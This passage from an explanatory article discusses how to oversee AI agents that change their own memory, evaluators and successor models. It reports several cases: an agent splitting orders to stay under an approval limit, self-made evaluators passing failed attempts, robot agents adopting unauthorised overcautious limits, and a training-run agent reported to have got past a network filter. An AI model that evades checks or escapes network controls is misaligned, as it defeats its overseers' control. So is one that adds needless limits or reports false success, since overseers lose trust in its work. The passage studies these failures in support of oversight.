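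In a follow-up, Tallam gave two other models a fixed memory of 50 general technical questions and answers. After the restoration, the models' answers still differed in meaning from the originals by about 80% as much as before. But the memory was unrelated to the edited description, so it could hardly have preserved the description's influence. Tallam acknowledges that the follow-up can't distinguish a lasting influence from the ordinary effect of adding text to a prompt.

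The practical lesson is the same under either explanation, because restoring the description did not restore the behaviour. The model's weights never changed, and deleting the memory as well would have given the model exactly the same input as at the start, but the agent would have lost everything useful it had learned since. A company could instead send every new note through the gate, but an agent may write hundreds of notes a week, and a note like "Split large orders" may look like harmless advice about saving time.

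Tallam recommends reviewing memory as often as it changes and regularly comparing the agent's behaviour with an earlier baseline. For example, the company could give the purchasing agent the same 20 test requests every month. If one were for $900 of toner, the company would see the agent split the order. This takes less work than reading all the notes, but it can reveal only changes that affect at least one of the 20 requests.

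Another remedy is to check the agent's actions, whatever its notes contain. *REINS* (2026) describes a system that plans a vehicle's path in highway driving and writes rules into its own memory. Before each action, it predicts what will happen and rejects the action if the outcome looks unsafe. A bad rule will then usually lead to a rejected action rather than an accident. Collisions occurred in 5.4% of the episodes that used a self-written rule and 5.8% of those that didn't. The protection depends on how accurate the predictions are, and the system has to make one every time it acts.

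For the purchasing agent, the gate could add up each week's orders from the same supplier instead of checking them one at a time. That would catch the two $450 orders, but it would also hold up an office that really had run out of toner twice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions among the field's main unsolved problems.

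### An evaluator that is wrong or out of date

If a system keeps whatever its evaluator approves, a faulty evaluator can redirect it as effectively as a new rule. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that learn from their own experience, cites an extreme case. An agent saved a success checker, and 91% of the later attempts that the checker passed had actually failed.

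The case comes from *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study in which language models wrote and improved control programs for robots. In one part, the agent practised in simulation with no instructions and no outside judge, so it had to build its own test of whether an object had ended up in the right place. In one run, Claude Opus 5 calibrated its test on 16 attempts. Only three failed, and in all three nothing had moved, so the agent had no example of an object that moved but landed in the wrong place.

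The test went on to pass 699 attempts, of which about 636 had failed. Because the agent stopped trying whenever the test reported success, 637 attempts ended without another grasp. The agent also saved the verdict in its memory as a fact, which carried over to every later session. The run succeeded on 4.6% of its final tasks, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same setup but without that test. Wang and colleagues warn that identical setups often give very different results, so the test may not explain the whole gap.

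This evaluator was badly calibrated from the start, rather than out of date, and nothing in the system required anyone to retest it. An outside check of five randomly chosen passes would almost certainly have exposed the problem. If 91% of the passes are wrong, the chance that all five are correct is about six in a million.

The same study found many rules that agents had made for themselves and never retested. In 87 of the 116 failures or partial successes on real robots, the program had stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen itself, typically after a single incident in practice. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 limited the arm's reach to 0.49 metres, although tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended it to 0.56 metres. These rules mostly made the robots too cautious, but they governed what the robots did even though nobody had authorised them.

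Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied an evaluator that went out of date. Some image generators can also interpret images, so they can score how well their own pictures match the user's request. Training then rewards the generator for pictures that score well. As training changed the generator, the correlation between its scores and those of three outside models fell from 0.76 to 0.18, even though Chen and Pan had frozen the evaluator. The new pictures still looked normal but matched the requests less well. For example, a van had replaced a truck in one of them.

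*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of evaluators for robots, gives a general reason for this. Training moves a system towards whatever the evaluator overrates, so an evaluator can match people's judgments of ordinary attempts and still fail on the ones that training favours.

When the evaluator and the generator shared weights, training changed the evaluator too. Chen and Pan tested the evaluator repeatedly on a fixed set of good and bad images, and its score for ranking the good ones higher fell from 0.812 to 0.630, where 0.5 is guessing. Nobody had proposed a change to the evaluator, so a gate for such changes would have had nothing to review.

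Updating the evaluator helps only if the new information comes from outside. Chen and Pan retrained theirs on its own verdicts before each new round of training. Its agreement with the outside models recovered each time, but the peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth. They did better by locking the evaluator after a short warm-up and sending one in sixteen images to the outside models. On both benchmarks and with both generators they tried, this beat training with an outside score for every image. The remedy is easy to apply because the outside judges are also programs, but those programs consistently miss some flaws too.

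Using human judgment takes more work. *VeriFine* (2026) describes a system that asks people for help when its judge's scores keep rising but performance on a fixed test set does not. Luo and colleagues report that experts settled the disagreements in a test on reasoning about driving, and the judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85. Someone has to maintain the fixed test set as well as answer the system's questions.

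Luo and colleagues recommend keeping the evaluator fixed during each update, then testing it on current results, revising it if necessary and rescoring the old data. They also recommend recording which version of a component each check applied to, so that the check counts as out of date when the component changes. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) treats stored advice similarly. If a robot has stored advice to avoid its learned grasping skill, and the skill is then replaced, the system marks the advice as unverified instead of deleting it. The robot can then find out whether the new skill works, though this leads to some failed attempts.

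The purchasing agent's company could apply the same rule to its price check. If suppliers start charging separately for shipping, the check should lose its approval until someone has tested it on the new invoices. In the meantime, the manager would have to review orders by hand.

### Building the next model

The purchasing agent changes itself when it raises its own limit, but not when it helps train next year's purchasing model. It might, for example, choose past orders for the new model to learn from. If many of them are split orders, the new model may learn to split orders too, and a gate for the agent's self-changes would never receive a proposal.

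A program that edits its own source code can read the lines it is replacing. A language model that helps build another model works much as human researchers do, by selecting data, adjusting settings and comparing test results. It can't read the new model's rules from the weights, so it might fail to pass on its own rules even if it tried. But training a large model takes much longer than editing a file and usually involves more people, so people have more chances to intervene.

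In the SEAR study, Wang and colleagues inspected 40 sessions in which Opus 5 collected data and trained a separate model to control a robot. The agent looked at a recording of the trained model's behaviour in only 10 of them. Agents that wrote control programs directly looked at images in 84% to 96% of sessions. The agents training a model could still see its scores, but a score may not show how the model achieved it.

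A replacement model can also inherit habits through stored notes and code. On the study's hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9% of the time without saved material, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with material that Opus 5 had written. The inherited material helped in this case, but if the company replaces the purchasing agent's model and keeps its notes, the new model may start splitting orders on its first day.

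AI companies already use their models to develop new ones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic notes that its own models produced the ratings behind the figure. If those models overrate Claude's part in a project, the figure is too high.

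The figure also doesn't show who decides what rules the next model will follow. Claude could lead a quarter of the research while people choose the goals and approve every training run, or it could lead much less and still write the examples that shape a model's values. In June, Anthropic described one future in which progress stalls, a second in which efficiency keeps rising while people control the direction, and a third with full recursive self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company sees itself on the second path.

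One remedy is to treat a training run as an action that must pass a gate. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

An incident at OpenAI that month shows why a gate at release may come too late. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. The company said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which leaves the decision with the company that wants to train the model.

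Pausing takes time and leaves expensive hardware idle, and a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. A safety case is also difficult to make before training because the model doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from earlier models and from the limits on the training environment. If an earlier model helped write the tests, a fault in that model could affect both the new model and the case for its safety.

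Luo and colleagues, like Soni, would not let the part that makes improvements relax the checks on its own work. They also recommend repeating the same tests on each generation, because a higher average score can hide tasks that the previous version handled better. They derive these requirements from past failures, and nobody has yet tested them over several generations of a self-improving robot.

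### People who approve by habit

Most of these remedies give people more to review. At Anthropic, Claude already produces code faster than people can check it, and review is the slowest part of writing software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time.

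Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two hours to review. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 hours to 2.8, and review takes up 71% of it. Even if the writing took no time, the whole process would be only five times as fast. Any further gain has to come from shorter reviews, which puts pressure on reviewers to read less carefully.

The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produces 2.6 million public code submissions a week on the hosting site GitHub, or 4.5% of the public total. That figure doesn't show how carefully anyone reads the submissions.

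An approval rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. A manager who approves 98% of the purchasing agent's requests may be inattentive, or the agent may make good requests. To find out, the company could plant requests that the manager should refuse. If the manager refuses only 12 of 20, about 40% of similar bad requests are probably getting through. The test takes some of the manager's time, and the company has to make sure that no planted order reaches a supplier.

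Removing duplicate proposals can reduce how much people have to review. The driving system in *REINS* generated roughly 39,000 proposals for its memory over 1,000 episodes. At one minute each, a person would need 650 hours to read them. An automatic check accepted 79.9%, but nearly all of those repeated rules the system already had. Only 57 were new, and people could audit all of them by hand. They found that 54 were consistent with driving guidelines, while the other three were too specific and the system never used them again.

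The drawback is that the program grouping the proposals becomes part of the gate. If it treated a $600 limit and a $6,000 limit as the same request, the manager might never see the larger one.

Architecting Autonomy's *When the Governor Is Autonomous*, an essay without measurements, argues that someone who approves every suggestion unchanged is only ratifying the system's judgment. It also describes how even a careful manager can lose their role. Each time the manager settles an unusual case, the system saves the decision and applies it to similar cases. Eventually it may have a saved answer for everything, and requests stop reaching the manager. A person authorised every rule, but nobody is deciding whether those rules still make sense.

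The company could make saved decisions expire after a year. The manager would then have to answer some old questions again, and most of the answers would probably be the same. Expiry dates also work only if the manager reconsiders each case instead of renewing the whole list.

Some proposals are too complicated for the manager to judge. The company could require the agent to break them into smaller changes, though that makes drift more likely. It could also ask someone other than the agent to test the proposal and explain the results. For some software, a proof checker like Amin's could check the code, so people would only have to decide what the code must guarantee. Independent tests and proofs both take longer than a manager's approval, so many useful changes would have to wait.

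Luo and colleagues suggest saving people's attention for cases where automatic checks are least reliable, such as irreversible actions, unfamiliar situations, disagreements between checks, and proposed changes to a safety component. Some robot systems estimate novelty and risk, and request help when either is high enough. The threshold can depend on how many interruptions people can handle, but the estimate may miss a dangerous case. Fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean less work, because people may spend the time saved labelling results, auditing decisions and maintaining the checks.
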